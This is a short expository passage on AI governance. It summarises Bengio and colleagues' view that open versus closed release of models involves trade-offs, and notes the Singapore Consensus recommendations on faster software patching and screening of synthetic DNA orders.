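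Bengio and colleagues think some models could enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power. They therefore don't recommend one rule for every model. If open-weight models stay 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, as they estimate, a developer that withholds a dangerous model gains only a limited time before somebody releases a similar one. The value of that delay depends on how others use it. The Singapore Consensus recommends patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help even against a model that never refuses a request.
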